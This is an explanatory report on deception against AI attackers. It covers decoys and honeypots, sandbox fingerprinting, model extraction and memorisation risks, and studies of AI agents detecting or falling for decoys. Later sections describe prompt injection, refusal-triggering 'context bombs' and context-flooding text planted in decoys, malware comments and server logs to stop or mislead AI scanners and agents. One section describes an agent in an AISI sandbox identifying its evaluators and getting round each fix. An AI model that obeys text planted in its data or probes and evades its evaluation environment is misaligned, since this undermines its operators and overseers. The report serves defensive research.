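The researchers found hundreds of fingerprints. All four emulators, for example, used a fixed computer name, which malware could check for. The researchers had disconnected the test machine from the internet, so the tests did not alert the antivirus companies. An attacker could do the same with a purchased copy. A product that reported only "malicious" or "safe" would leak information more slowly, but its users would not learn which malware they had.

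Blackthorne and colleagues cite a study by Lastline Labs, a security company, in which more than 80% of malware from the second half of 2015 tried in some way to evade analysis. This figure includes generic tricks, such as waiting for the analysis to end, so it does not show how many malware authors had measured a particular sandbox.

An AI agent can search a sandbox without a prepared list of details to look for. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and recognised the cloud provider. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand customised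 AI models and used their names to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research.

AISI tried to close the leaks after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. When AISI added an intermediary server to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it. Removing details also has a limit, because an unusually empty system is itself a sign of a test.

The experiment is a useful warning for anyone who plans to study AI attackers in a high-interaction honeypot, because the honeypot may contain traces of the company that runs it and an agent can read every configuration file. But AISI explicitly asked the agent to investigate, and the agent was not attacking anything. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what an agent can find than of how often one would look.

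### Proof Pudding and model extraction

If a detector's answers are detailed enough, an outsider can use them to build a copy of the detector. This happened to an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter added its numerical scores to each message's headers, the technical information that most readers never see. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides code that used these scores to train a copy. The case became known as Proof Pudding.

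MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records how they did it. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. From these they chose a score that tracked the filter's overall rating of an email. It usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring their order.

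With the copy on their own computer, they could test as many words as they liked without Proofpoint seeing anything. They searched for the words that changed the score most. "Tyson" improved an email's score and "unsub" worsened it, which suggests that the network had learned quirks of the filter as well as sensible signs of spam. They then used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

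The sender of an email does not normally see the headers that the recipient's mail system adds. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores in them could come back in a bounce message. If a company's settings allowed mail for a nonexistent employee past the filter, another server might return it to the sender with the scores attached. An attacker could therefore see scores without an account at the company or a copy of the product.

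Proofpoint and MITRE disagree about how much this mattered. MITRE says the emails bypassed the protection system. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, or at all to detect malware. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer system that adjusted its scores for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

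Both accounts are compatible with the main result that lessons from the copy improved scores on the original. Neither gives the proportion of malicious emails that reached an inbox but would otherwise have been stopped, so the practical damage remains unclear. Proofpoint is a party to the dispute, but its point about updates is a good one, because a copy stops being accurate once the original changes.

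An attacker who can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs can train a new model to give the same answers, a technique called model extraction. Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommend it "all the time" because attacks on the copy need no further contact with the original.

Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels. Suppose an email scores 400 and the filter blocks anything below 500. If removing one word raises the score to 430, the attacker knows that the change helped. A filter that returned only "blocked" would give the same answer both times. Scores for several categories are even more useful because they show which categories the model confuses with each other.

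Hiding the scores makes extraction harder but may not prevent it. MITRE describes a test on Kaspersky's antivirus product in which researchers ran malicious and harmless files through the scanner and used its verdicts to train a substitute. They altered malware until the substitute missed it, and the real product then missed most of the altered files too. It helped that they knew which features of a file the detector examined, which they had learned by reverse-engineering the part of the product that ran on the user's computer.

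Model extraction matters less for an ordinary honeypot, which does not give intruders a score. It could matter for a system that moves suspicious visitors from a real server to a decoy. An intruder who can tell the server from the decoy learns whether the system flagged their latest behaviour, and could collect these results as they would a detector's verdicts. DerbyCon's *42* (2019), the abstract of the talk that presented Proof Pudding, also promises code for detecting sandboxes with machine learning. Sandbox detection of this kind resembles model extraction because the attacker trains a model on information the defence reveals.

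### Can a model repeat private logs?

A model can also memorise its training data, which means it can reproduce particular items rather than only general patterns. This risk applies to companies that fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of their own data. If an assistant such as CyberAlly repeated the incident records it was trained on, an intruder with a stolen staff account might be able to obtain machine names, passwords or the locations of decoys by asking for them.

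An attacker may be able to learn from a model without making it recite its training data. Pearce and Severi describe membership inference, in which an attacker who already has an item tests whether it was in the training data. The method works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. An intruder who had found a server with a tempting name would need only a sign that the name was on the company's list of decoys, not the whole list.

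Honeypot logs are a likely source of memorised secrets because models memorise repeated text more easily. The attackers change from entry to entry, but the honeypot's own name and address may appear in every one. If a model trained on a list of good decoys learns to identify them, it must have memorised the list, because good decoys follow no pattern that separates them from real systems.

A defender can test for memorisation by adding invented secrets to the training data, such as a random six-digit number in a log entry. After training, the tester ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each as the completion of that entry. If the model has not memorised the secret, the inserted number's rank should be random. If the inserted number ranks first, the model has revealed about 20 bits of information, enough to pick one item out of a million. Researchers call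 these invented secrets canaries too, although they measure leakage and do not raise an alert.

There appear to be no published results for models fine-tuned on honeypot logs or lists of decoys. Measurements on other kinds of text can't substitute for them, because memorisation depends on model size, how often the model saw each item and how the attacker questions it. For now, the danger to deception systems is a reasonable inference.

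A company can avoid much of the risk from a decoy list by leaving it out of the training data. The assistant can instead look up decoys in a database that checks the user's identity first. Logs are harder to clean. Deleting the honeypot's address removes the most obvious secret, but an intruder chose much of the remaining text. In principle, someone could leave a unique phrase on a suspected decoy and test months later whether the phrase was in the logs used to train a model. This would be a slow version of the probe-response attack, using the model instead of the public report.

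## Do AI attackers do better when they know about decoys?

Fingerprints and sensor lists help an attacker only if they change how an attack turns out. Researchers have tested this by comparing attackers who were told about decoys with attackers who weren't. A warned attacker knows only that decoys may be present, while an equipped attacker has specific fingerprints of decoys and knows what they mean. So far, warnings have mostly made attackers less successful, while fingerprints have made AI agents much better at telling decoys from real systems.

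### Warning human attackers

The best evidence about people comes from the Tularosa study, reported in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021). More than 130 professional red-teamers, whose job is to attack organisations' systems with permission, each spent a day trying to break into an identical copy of a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which looked like ordinary machines in a scan, but every attack on them failed. Separately, the researchers told some participants that "there may be deception on the network." This produced four groups, and the final analysis covered 123 people, 28 to 35 per group.

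People who had both decoys and a warning made the least progress. One measure of progress was participants' use of EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the researchers had left open on several real machines and decoys. The researchers ran the recorded traffic through intrusion-detection software to find attempts against real machines, and searched participants' screen recordings for success and failure messages.

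| Decoys | Warning | Average alerts for attempts on real machines | Success messages in the group | Failure messages in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.87 | 235 | 1,121 |
| No | Yes | 3.82 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Yes | No | 2.90 | 93 | 3,015 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.87 | 107 | 1,098 |

The warning sharply reduced the number of attempts when decoys were present but hardly changed it when they were absent. The differences in success and failure messages were not statistically significant, but the high number of failures in the third group fits an earlier pilot study, in which people who did not know about the decoys kept repeating attacks that could not work and often blamed themselves or their tools. The warning seems to have helped people avoid that mistake but not get further into the network.

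Warned people ran into decoys sooner than unwarned people. They set off their first decoy alert after an average of 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned people. They also aimed Metasploit, a popular attack program, at twice as many decoys (an average of 3.4, compared with 1.7). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that warned people went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." But in the pilot study, the researchers had told people specifically to expect decoy systems, and this slowed their first actions. A vague warning may therefore be more distracting than a precise one.

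The participants had little to lose by setting off an alert. A criminal who could lose access to a valuable victim might respond to the same warning by being careful. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left non-significant ones out of the paper for lack of space, so the effect of the warning may be less consistent than it looks.

### Warning AI agents

An AI agent that hasn't been warned about decoys can spend nearly all its effort on them. In *Perry* (2025), a test of several deception strategies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90% of its commands at decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them. The theft counts are too small to show that the decoys prevented theft, and the model is now old.

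Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud systems, ran a much larger test in 2026 and included a warning like the one in the Tularosa study. It gave ten models limited access to a controlled Amazon cloud environment and recorded 951 attack runs. The agents that gained administrator rights did so in an average of 14 minutes. Tracebit found that canaries raised an alert before the first critical action in 95.9% of the runs that ended in compromise, with a median lead of eight minutes.

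Telling the agents that deception might be present, with nothing else about the environment changed, cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%, according to Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026). Tracebit attributes the drop to attackers slowing down and second-guessing each target when they suspect bait. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the Tularosa result.

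The fall in compromise does not show whether the warned agents touched fewer canaries. An agent that grew cautious and stopped early might have done less damage but also avoided setting off the alarm. That would limit the immediate harm, but the defender might not learn that an intruder was inside.

Tracebit also has a stake in the result. When it announced the study, it described offensive AI agents as "an existential threat" to companies like itself, because its customers wanted to know whether canaries still worked against such agents. A finding that agents trip canaries, and that the mere possibility of canaries deters them, is very good for its sales. However, Tracebit co-founder Cox (2026) acknowledges in *Context bombs* that defenders cannot use the warning directly, since they do not write the attacker's prompt.

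Defenders can put information about decoys where an agent will find it. In October 2026, Tracebit planted a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries, and tested its effect on GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek (*Making attacking agents pay*, 2026). The models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only two of 40 with it. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched.

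Tracebit tested seven models and singled out these four, so the average effect across all seven was probably smaller. The report also named particular targets rather than giving only a general warning. In effect, Tracebit gave the agents false information about which systems were decoys, and they acted on it. An agent that trusts what it reads about decoys can be steered away from real systems as easily as from fake ones.

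### Giving an AI agent fingerprints

Cordeiro and colleagues ran the clearest test of an attacker equipped to detect decoys. Their agent, Rouxii, has fixed programs for probing a network. A language model chooses which programs to run and uses the results to classify each service as real, a honeypot or absent.

The experiment compared two versions of the agent that used the same models, probes and targets. The unequipped version received the raw probe results. The equipped version received the same results with any known fingerprints pointed out, plus a rule for using them to classify a service. Any difference in performance therefore had to come from the added information.

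The researchers used three modestly sized, openly available models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested them on eleven network setups, which combined a real SSH server with three honeypots in different ways. The honeypots were Cowrie, Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers, and GasPot, which imitates the gauges on petrol station tanks. Twelve rounds produced 1,544 reports, including those from two other attack programs run for comparison.

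The unequipped agents correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%), while the equipped agents identified 979 (97%). In every round, the unequipped agents identified at most 24% and the equipped agents at least 94%. The unequipped agents also mistook the real SSH server for a honeypot more often, in 7 of 142 cases compared with 1 of 142 for the equipped agents.

Both versions had almost the same evidence. On the industrial services, the unequipped agents' probes found known fingerprints in 853 of 857 cases, and the equipped agents' probes found them in all 861. Yet the equipped agents identified 97% of the industrial honeypots, while the unequipped agents identified only 11% because they usually failed to link the fingerprints to honeypots.

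They did much better with SSH, identifying Cowrie in 98 of 144 cases. Gemma 4 recognised it all 48 times and never misjudged the real server. In one case it detected that the honeypot accepted a series of nonsensical usernames and passwords. But the unequipped agents missed all 216 decoys that used Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included more about common protocols. If so, a published fingerprint helps an AI attacker most with unusual equipment, which the training data covers least.

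The experiment's major limit is that the prompt supplied fingerprints of the same honeypots the agents then faced. The result therefore shows that an agent can use published knowledge, but not that it became good at spotting new decoys. The probing software also found the fingerprints and attached them to its results, so an ordinary script could have applied the same rule as the agents.

A private decoy with no published fingerprint would be a much harder test, as would a decoy that changes during the attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services in response to what an agent has done. A fixed list of fingerprints would presumably help less against it. But internet scans by Vetterl and Clayton showed that many real honeypots run old, unmodified software, and Rouxii's result applies to those fairly directly.

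The results from the two other attack programs are weaker evidence than they appear. PentestGPT identified 11% of the honeypots and never properly engaged with 626 of the 1,008. It took up to 149 minutes to complete a round, compared with about five for the unequipped Rouxii. Deception may not explain these results, because PentestGPT was using general tools that could not communicate over the industrial protocols, and it spent time waiting for replies that never came. It might have struggled just as much with a real controller, but the study had no real industrial equipment for comparison.

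### What recognition could be worth

To illustrate what these rates could mean for an attacker, suppose there are 1,000 possible targets, of which 200 are decoys. The one-in-five figure comes from the census of exposed industrial systems that Cordeiro and colleagues cite. The attacker uses Rouxii to classify every target and attacks only those it labels real.

| Outcome per 1,000 targets | Unequipped agent | Equipped agent |
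|---|---|---|
| Decoys judged real | 163 | 6 |
| Real systems judged real | 761 | 794 |
| Real systems wrongly skipped | 39 | 6 |
| Chance that a target judged real is a decoy | 17.6% | 0.7% |

An attacker who chose targets at random would hit a decoy 20% of the time, so the unequipped agent's judgement is almost worthless. The difference between the two agents grows with the number of targets. An attacker who picked ten targets that the unequipped agent judged real would have about an 86% chance of hitting at least one decoy, compared with about 7% for ten targets that the equipped agent judged real.

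The calculation assumes that the decoys the attacker encounters are like those in the experiment and that the attacker has the right fingerprints for them. It also assumes that the agent mistakes other real systems for decoys as rarely as it did the SSH server. This last assumption is a large one, because the false-alarm rate comes only from SSH, while the census covers industrial equipment.

A higher false-alarm rate would make the attacker skip more real targets but would not greatly increase the risk that a remaining target is a decoy. If the equipped agent wrongly rejected 20% of real systems, it would skip 160 of them, but still only 0.9% of the targets it judged real would be decoys. Poorer recognition of decoys would raise that share far more, to about 11% if the agent caught only half of them.

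In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini two decoy detectors and a limited budget for using the model. The agent faced eight honeypots and twelve real, deliberately vulnerable machines. Before login, the first detector, inspired by Vetterl and Clayton's protocol tests, rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines.

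The second detector ran after the agent had broken in. It checked whether commands behaved as they would on a real system, then tried to send data from the machine to a server that the researchers controlled. If the data did not arrive, the agent moved on. This cut the average amount the agent wasted on each honeypot it entered from $0.50 to $0.04, a fall of 91.6%.

With $5 to spend, the agent confirmed an average of 3.66 real machines per run. An agent that divided its money equally among the machines averaged 3.00, and one that chose machines at random averaged 2.33, with three runs each. The maximum was four per run, because the underlying agent could break into only four of the real machines. With $1, all three approaches did equally badly.

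This comes closest to testing whether an equipped agent breaks into more real systems, and the advantage is modest. Part of that advantage also came from a rule unrelated to decoys, which lowered a target's priority as the agent spent more on it. Without that rule, the average fell from 3.66 to 0.33. Removing the first detector lowered it only to 3.33, and removing the second lowered it to 2.66.

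The second detector's perfect score also depended on the test network, where Xie and colleagues had blocked outgoing connections from the honeypots but allowed them from the real machines. Defenders often restrict honeypots this way, but a company may restrict its real servers too, and the detector would then mistake those for honeypots.

### Recognising bait and taking it anyway

Recognizing a decoy helps an attacker only if the attacker acts on it. A questionnaire called Honeyquest gives some evidence about this. In the original version, 47 people with experience of security competitions or professional work looked at static examples of what an attacker might see, some containing decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the decoys made participants about 22% less likely to identify a real weakness.

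Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the test to 21 AI models in *Hacking the Hackers*. The models saw 174 examples, such as file listings and web server logs, and marked the lines that looked worth attacking and those that looked like traps. They fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But they also found real weaknesses 77.6% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

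The models often suspected a trap and attacked it anyway. When a model said in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it still marked the trap for attack 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, reasoned that a web server with an absurdly old version number might be a honeypot but was still "worth probing". Across the 21 models, those that named traps more often were no better at avoiding them.

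Decoys did not distract the models from real weaknesses either. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend using decoys to detect AI attackers rather than relying on them to draw attackers away from valuable systems. They add that the bait can be obvious, since the models readily took conspicuous passwords and keys that a person might distrust.

The test probably exaggerates how reckless an agent would be in a real attack. As hrbrmstr notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), each model answered a single fixed prompt without tools or memory. Marking a line carried no penalty and set off no alarm, so it may have been sensible to mark anything that could be useful. If a model marked more lines than a person did, it would find more real weaknesses and also take more bait, which could explain part of both gaps.

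Two of the models, WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, had extra security training. They took the bait 72% and 63% of the time, respectively. Both rates are below the average but within the general-purpose models' range of 61% to 92%. The two models also rarely mentioned traps in their reasoning, so they probably hadn't learned to recognise them. Measuring the effect of the security training would require testing the same models without it.

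Prinos and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, but their own figures leave some room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%, while the rate fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, and even the lowest of these rates is almost twice the human rate. But stronger models have since appeared, and Tracebit has also found that more capable models are harder to deceive.

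Rouxii's agents also did not always avoid honeypots they had identified. When the researchers mentioned that honeypots were present and asked for the next step, the equipped agents recommended exploiting 21% of the services they had identified as honeypots, and the unequipped agents recommended exploiting 27%. Some of these choices may have been deliberate, because Rouxii could also sabotage honeypots, so they are weaker evidence of poor judgement than the Honeyquest results.

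Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by building the decision into the agent's policy, which required the agent to abandon a machine once a detector's score fell below a set threshold. An attacker who worries that a model will reason its way into taking the bait can easily add a similar rule.

### Missing a decoy without noticing it

An agent may also avoid decoys simply because it has no use for them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) gives an example from a set of small experiments in which a small language model attacked a mock service that stored records. The service had a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key.

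The model found the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. It did the same when the decoys could change in response to its actions. These results conflict with Tracebit's view that agents try whatever they can reach because computing is cheap. An agent with a clear goal and an easy way to reach it may not explore at all. But Ghifiardi ran only one session with each type of decoy, so we can't tell much from them about how often agents would behave this way.

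Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the agent was already looking. In 60 sessions with an even smaller model, the debugging page either revealed the real key, did not exist, or showed a fake key that cut off anyone who used it.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported real records | Sessions in which the defence cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
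| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the weakness was enough to stop the theft, so the fake key could not reduce theft any further. The key did identify the attacker in all but one session. This supports putting decoys directly in an attacker's path, but Ghifiardi had told the model where to find both the debugging page and the records, so the model was very likely to see the bait.

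In another of Ghifiardi's tests, the decoy also caught an innocent agent. The agent had a legitimate task and the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, chose the key it found there over its own, and lost its access. This weakens the usual assumption that nobody has an innocent reason to touch a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alert as strong but not conclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiment.

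### Why the results differ

Tracebit found that a warning about decoys made agents much less successful, yet the Honeyquest models fell for most of the decoys even though their instructions were to look for traps. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and, according to hrbrmstr, suggest that the test environment, the prompts or the types of decoy could explain it.

The two results may not conflict. Every model in the Honeyquest test got the same prompt, which mentioned traps, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Without that mention, the models might have taken even more bait. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Prinos and colleagues counted how often a model chose a decoy and Tracebit counted how often an agent took over an account. In the Tularosa study, warned people touched more decoys and made less progress, so an attacker can do worse on both measures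 at once.

Slight hesitation can also have a large effect over a long attack. Suppose a full compromise takes ten steps and a warning makes the agent 17% less likely to complete each one. A single-answer test would measure only that 17% drop, but the agent's overall success rate would fall by about 85%, for example from 20% to 3%.

Warned and equipped attackers differ because a warning makes an attacker doubt every target, while a fingerprint helps it identify the decoys. Rouxii's equipped agents raised fewer false alarms on the real server, whereas they would have raised more if they had only become more suspicious.

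Rouxii also shows how the two kinds of information can work together. Cordeiro and colleagues asked each agent for its next step, then asked again after mentioning that honeypots were present. This reminder led agents equipped with a way to judge the evidence to back away from 40% of the targets they had first planned to attack, compared with 23% for unequipped agents. Some of those targets were real, so backing away was not always the right choice.

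Neither kind of information is hard for an attacker to supply. In an early demonstration, Tracebit found that a simple reminder about honeypots reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice on which cloud resources to attack. Tracebit predicted that even unsophisticated attackers would add such reminders to their prompts. Judging by its later study, a reminder alone might hurt attackers more than it helps them. A list of fingerprints would be more useful if it were accurate and covered the decoys in the victim's network.

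Attackers may soon not need to supply the list. Tracebit expects its research to end up in the data that companies use to train models. Gemma 4 could already recognise Cowrie without help. A model that learned more fingerprints in training would help every attacker who used it to recognise decoys, including attackers who had never heard of the fingerprints.

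## Can traps built for AI attackers be turned on defenders' own AI?

Tracebit's fake security report worked because the attacking agents treated it as true. Defenders' AI can make the same mistake, and attackers write much of what it reads. Malware scanners read attackers' programs, and AI assistants read logs, alerts and files from machines that intruders have used. When a defender shows that a piece of text can stop or mislead an attacking model, attackers may be able to use the same method on a defender's model.

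The best-known method is prompt injection, or planting instructions for a model to read. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains why AI malware scanners are vulnerable to it. A scanner gives the model instructions, then pastes in the suspect file. The model processes both as one run of text and cannot reliably tell where the instructions end and the file begins. An attacking agent is vulnerable in the same way when it opens a file on a decoy.

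### Traps made of text

Palisade's honeypot, which dates from late 2024, uses prompt injection to detect AI agents. It presents an instruction that a person or an ordinary script would have no reason to follow, so a visitor that follows it is probably a language model. The honeypot had confirmed only three agents by early 2026, but agents that ignored the instruction could have escaped notice.

Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced at about the same time, is designed to go beyond detection by using text injected through decoys to make an agent sabotage its own attack. In an active mode, the decoys lead the agent to compromise the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth*, a later paper that Pasquini co-wrote, warns that this can count as hacking back, which limits who can use it.

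*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which do not rely on prompt injection. Some exploit a model's biases or limited memory, for example by drawing the agent into a loop. One gets the agent to run untrusted code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the test, and the researchers released a free tool, CHeaT, that plants them automatically. Because the test used practice targets and 2025 models, it is weak evidence about current agents in real networks.

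A context bomb is a short text that triggers a model's safety guardrails by raising a subject that the model, or the company running it, refuses to handle. The agent then stops working. In July 2026, Cox reported 152 attack runs by five models in a controlled Amazon cloud account. Each agent started with limited access and could use any of ten routes to do more damage. In some runs, Tracebit put a context bomb in a decoy secret.

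| Models | Outcome | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
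| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

The clean account contained no decoys, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the text from the effect of having a decoy. But an ordinary decoy does not block an agent, so the text probably explains most of the fall. The figures for single models are rough because each model had only about 15 runs in each condition.

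Text about dangerous biology stopped Opus and Gemini, while text about politically sensitive topics in China worked best on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Finding wording that worked was harder than choosing a subject, because text that caused a refusal when a model read it alone mostly failed once an agent had built up tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of other material. Tracebit therefore tested many candidates automatically on agents doing routine work, discarded most of them, and published the rest.

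In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the term "context bomb" to traps that waste an agent's time or mislead it. One makes the agent crack layers of encryption, and another is a decoy service with practically endless pages. With nine such traps, OpenAI's Astra spent nearly nine times as long on an attack and completed less than half as many objectives as it did without them. This time the comparison runs also contained ordinary canaries, so the difference comes from the added traps.

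### The same tricks in malware

Attackers have been putting text aimed at AI systems into malware since at least January 2025. FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an intruder remote control of a computer, starts with a comment addressed to AI systems that describes the script as a harmless prime number generator. Computers skip comments when they run a script, so the text can affect only a person or AI system that reads the file. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces such tricks through 84 malware samples that Cisco's Talos security team collected up to July 2026.

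Early attempts were crude. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program containing an instruction for AI models to report that it was free of malware. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model followed the instruction. The trick can also backfire. Koi, a security company, had trained its scanner to look for this kind of manipulation, and it found a malicious software package because the package contained a message telling AI scanners that the code was legitimate.

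By June 2026, at least one malware developer was trying to make AI scanners refuse to analyze its code. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of spyware whose code began with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. A badly built scanner might send the beginning of the file to a model, which would refuse before reaching the malicious code.

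The security company ESET later found a similar comment, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. ESET also describes a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) before it reached the malicious part. CHeaT's traps also exploit models' limited memory.

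In Cisco's tests, the best of these tricks steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which the company added reassuring comments to known malicious scripts and queried various models 18,400 times. The effect depended on the class of model and the ratio of comments to code. These are laboratory results, and a scanner that also uses signatures or monitors a program's behaviour can still catch the malware. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so even a trick that usually fails may be worth including.

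Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the defender has set up the scanner. If the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result, the malware gets through. If it sends the file to another model or a human analyst, the refusal only draws attention to the file. ESET recommends further checks whenever an AI tool gives no output. Attackers have no equally easy remedy when their own AI agent stops, because that agent is carrying out the attack.

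Over time, though, attackers may find it easier to avoid refusals. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that people can modify openly available models to stop them refusing while keeping their main abilities. Tracebit has not tested context bombs on such models. A company that buys a scanner built on a commercial model usually can't remove the guardrails, so it may remain vulnerable to text that triggers refusals after serious attackers have switched to modified models.

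### Logs that contain instructions

An attacker can reach a defender's model through server logs, without sending malware. A web server normally records the addresses that visitors request, including requests that fail, and visitors choose those addresses. If a company asks an LLM agent to find out why its server is failing, the agent will read text in the log that outsiders wrote. That text could be an explicit instruction or a believable but false explanation of the fault that leads the agent to make a harmful repair. The attack works when the agent reads the log, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model's training data.

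Pasquini and colleagues examined this weakness in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The paper describes how manipulated telemetry can subvert LLM agents that run IT systems. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese also worked on Mantis, so they have used misleading text for both defence and offence.

Honeypots that imitate AI services are particularly likely to collect text of this kind. Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of one such honeypot, Ollure, for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions. Most were automated scans, but some visitors tried prompt injection on what they took to be a real model. Ollure answers from fixed rules and has no model, so the injections could not work, but they were still logged. A model that later summarised the logs would read them, even though the attackers had aimed them at something else.

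HIVE-AI, another honeypot that Elzer and colleagues discuss, uses language models to analyse the data it collects. Its designers put most of their effort into protecting that analysis from injection. The honeypot received 16,682 requests in 20 days at a single site. HIVE-AI is good evidence that researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives weaker support for the claim that attackers are deliberately targeting the models that process honeypot logs.

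The consequences are worse when the model can act on what it reads. Check Point notes that some malware analysts let a model run commands on their computers. A malware author who used CHeaT's trick of getting an agent to run untrusted code could take control of the analyst's machine. Companies also use AI agents to test their own security. *Say Shibboleth* cites work by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in which a malicious web server's replies hijacked an AI penetration tester. Mantis does much the same to an intruder's agent.

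AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an exploit that compromises Claude Code, the programming agent that GTG-1002 used for its attacks. The institute argues that policies to speed up the use of defensive AI ignore risks like this one, especially for critical infrastructure.

### Did attackers copy defenders?

The order in which these tricks appeared gives little support to the idea that attackers learned them from defenders:

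| Weakness | Defensive use | Use in malware | Which appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may obey text in its data | Palisade's honeypot and Mantis, late 2024 | FRUITSHELL, around January 2025 | Defensive use, by a few months |
| The model refuses certain subjects | Context bombs, July 2026 | Spyware described by Schneier, June 2026; GuardBreaker, August 2026 | Malware |
| The model has limited memory | CHeaT, August 2025 | Package described by ESET, 2026 | Defensive use, judging by publication dates |

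FRUITSHELL's developer could have read about Mantis or Palisade's honeypot, but did not need to, because Greshake and colleagues had already published a paper in 2023 on using text in outside data to compromise applications built on language models. FRUITSHELL's comment also has a different purpose. It presents the file as harmless, whereas Palisade and the Mantis researchers wanted to expose or sabotage an agent.

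Defenders copied the idea of context bombs from attackers. As Cox puts it, "Threat actors got here first". Tracebit took the idea from the malware that Check Point had found and from the refusal-triggering text in malicious packages. GuardBreaker is the only case here whose timing would fit attackers copying defenders. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) reported it on 31 August, seven weeks after Tracebit published its research. But the June spyware had already used the same trick, and a malware developer would be at least as likely to learn from other malware. UAC-0099 may also have thought of it independently.

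Attackers copy each other. Fetterman found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine scripts that were not versions of FRUITSHELL and came from at least four actors. The same kind of exact copying would be the best evidence that attackers had borrowed from defenders. Tracebit's context bombs are public, so investigators can search malware for them. Cisco's samples end in July 2026, the month Tracebit published the first set, so they are probably too early to contain any.

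Tracebit did give attackers thoroughly tested text, which the earlier malware had not. Its context bombs are short, still work when an agent has already read a great deal, and come with results for particular models. An attacker trying to stop a defender's investigating agent would need text with the same qualities. Text tested on attack agents might not work on a malware scanner with different instructions, but it would be a good starting point.

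Cox suggests that defenders protect their own agents by planting only text that affects other companies' models. Attackers have no such constraint and could include text for every major model in the same file.

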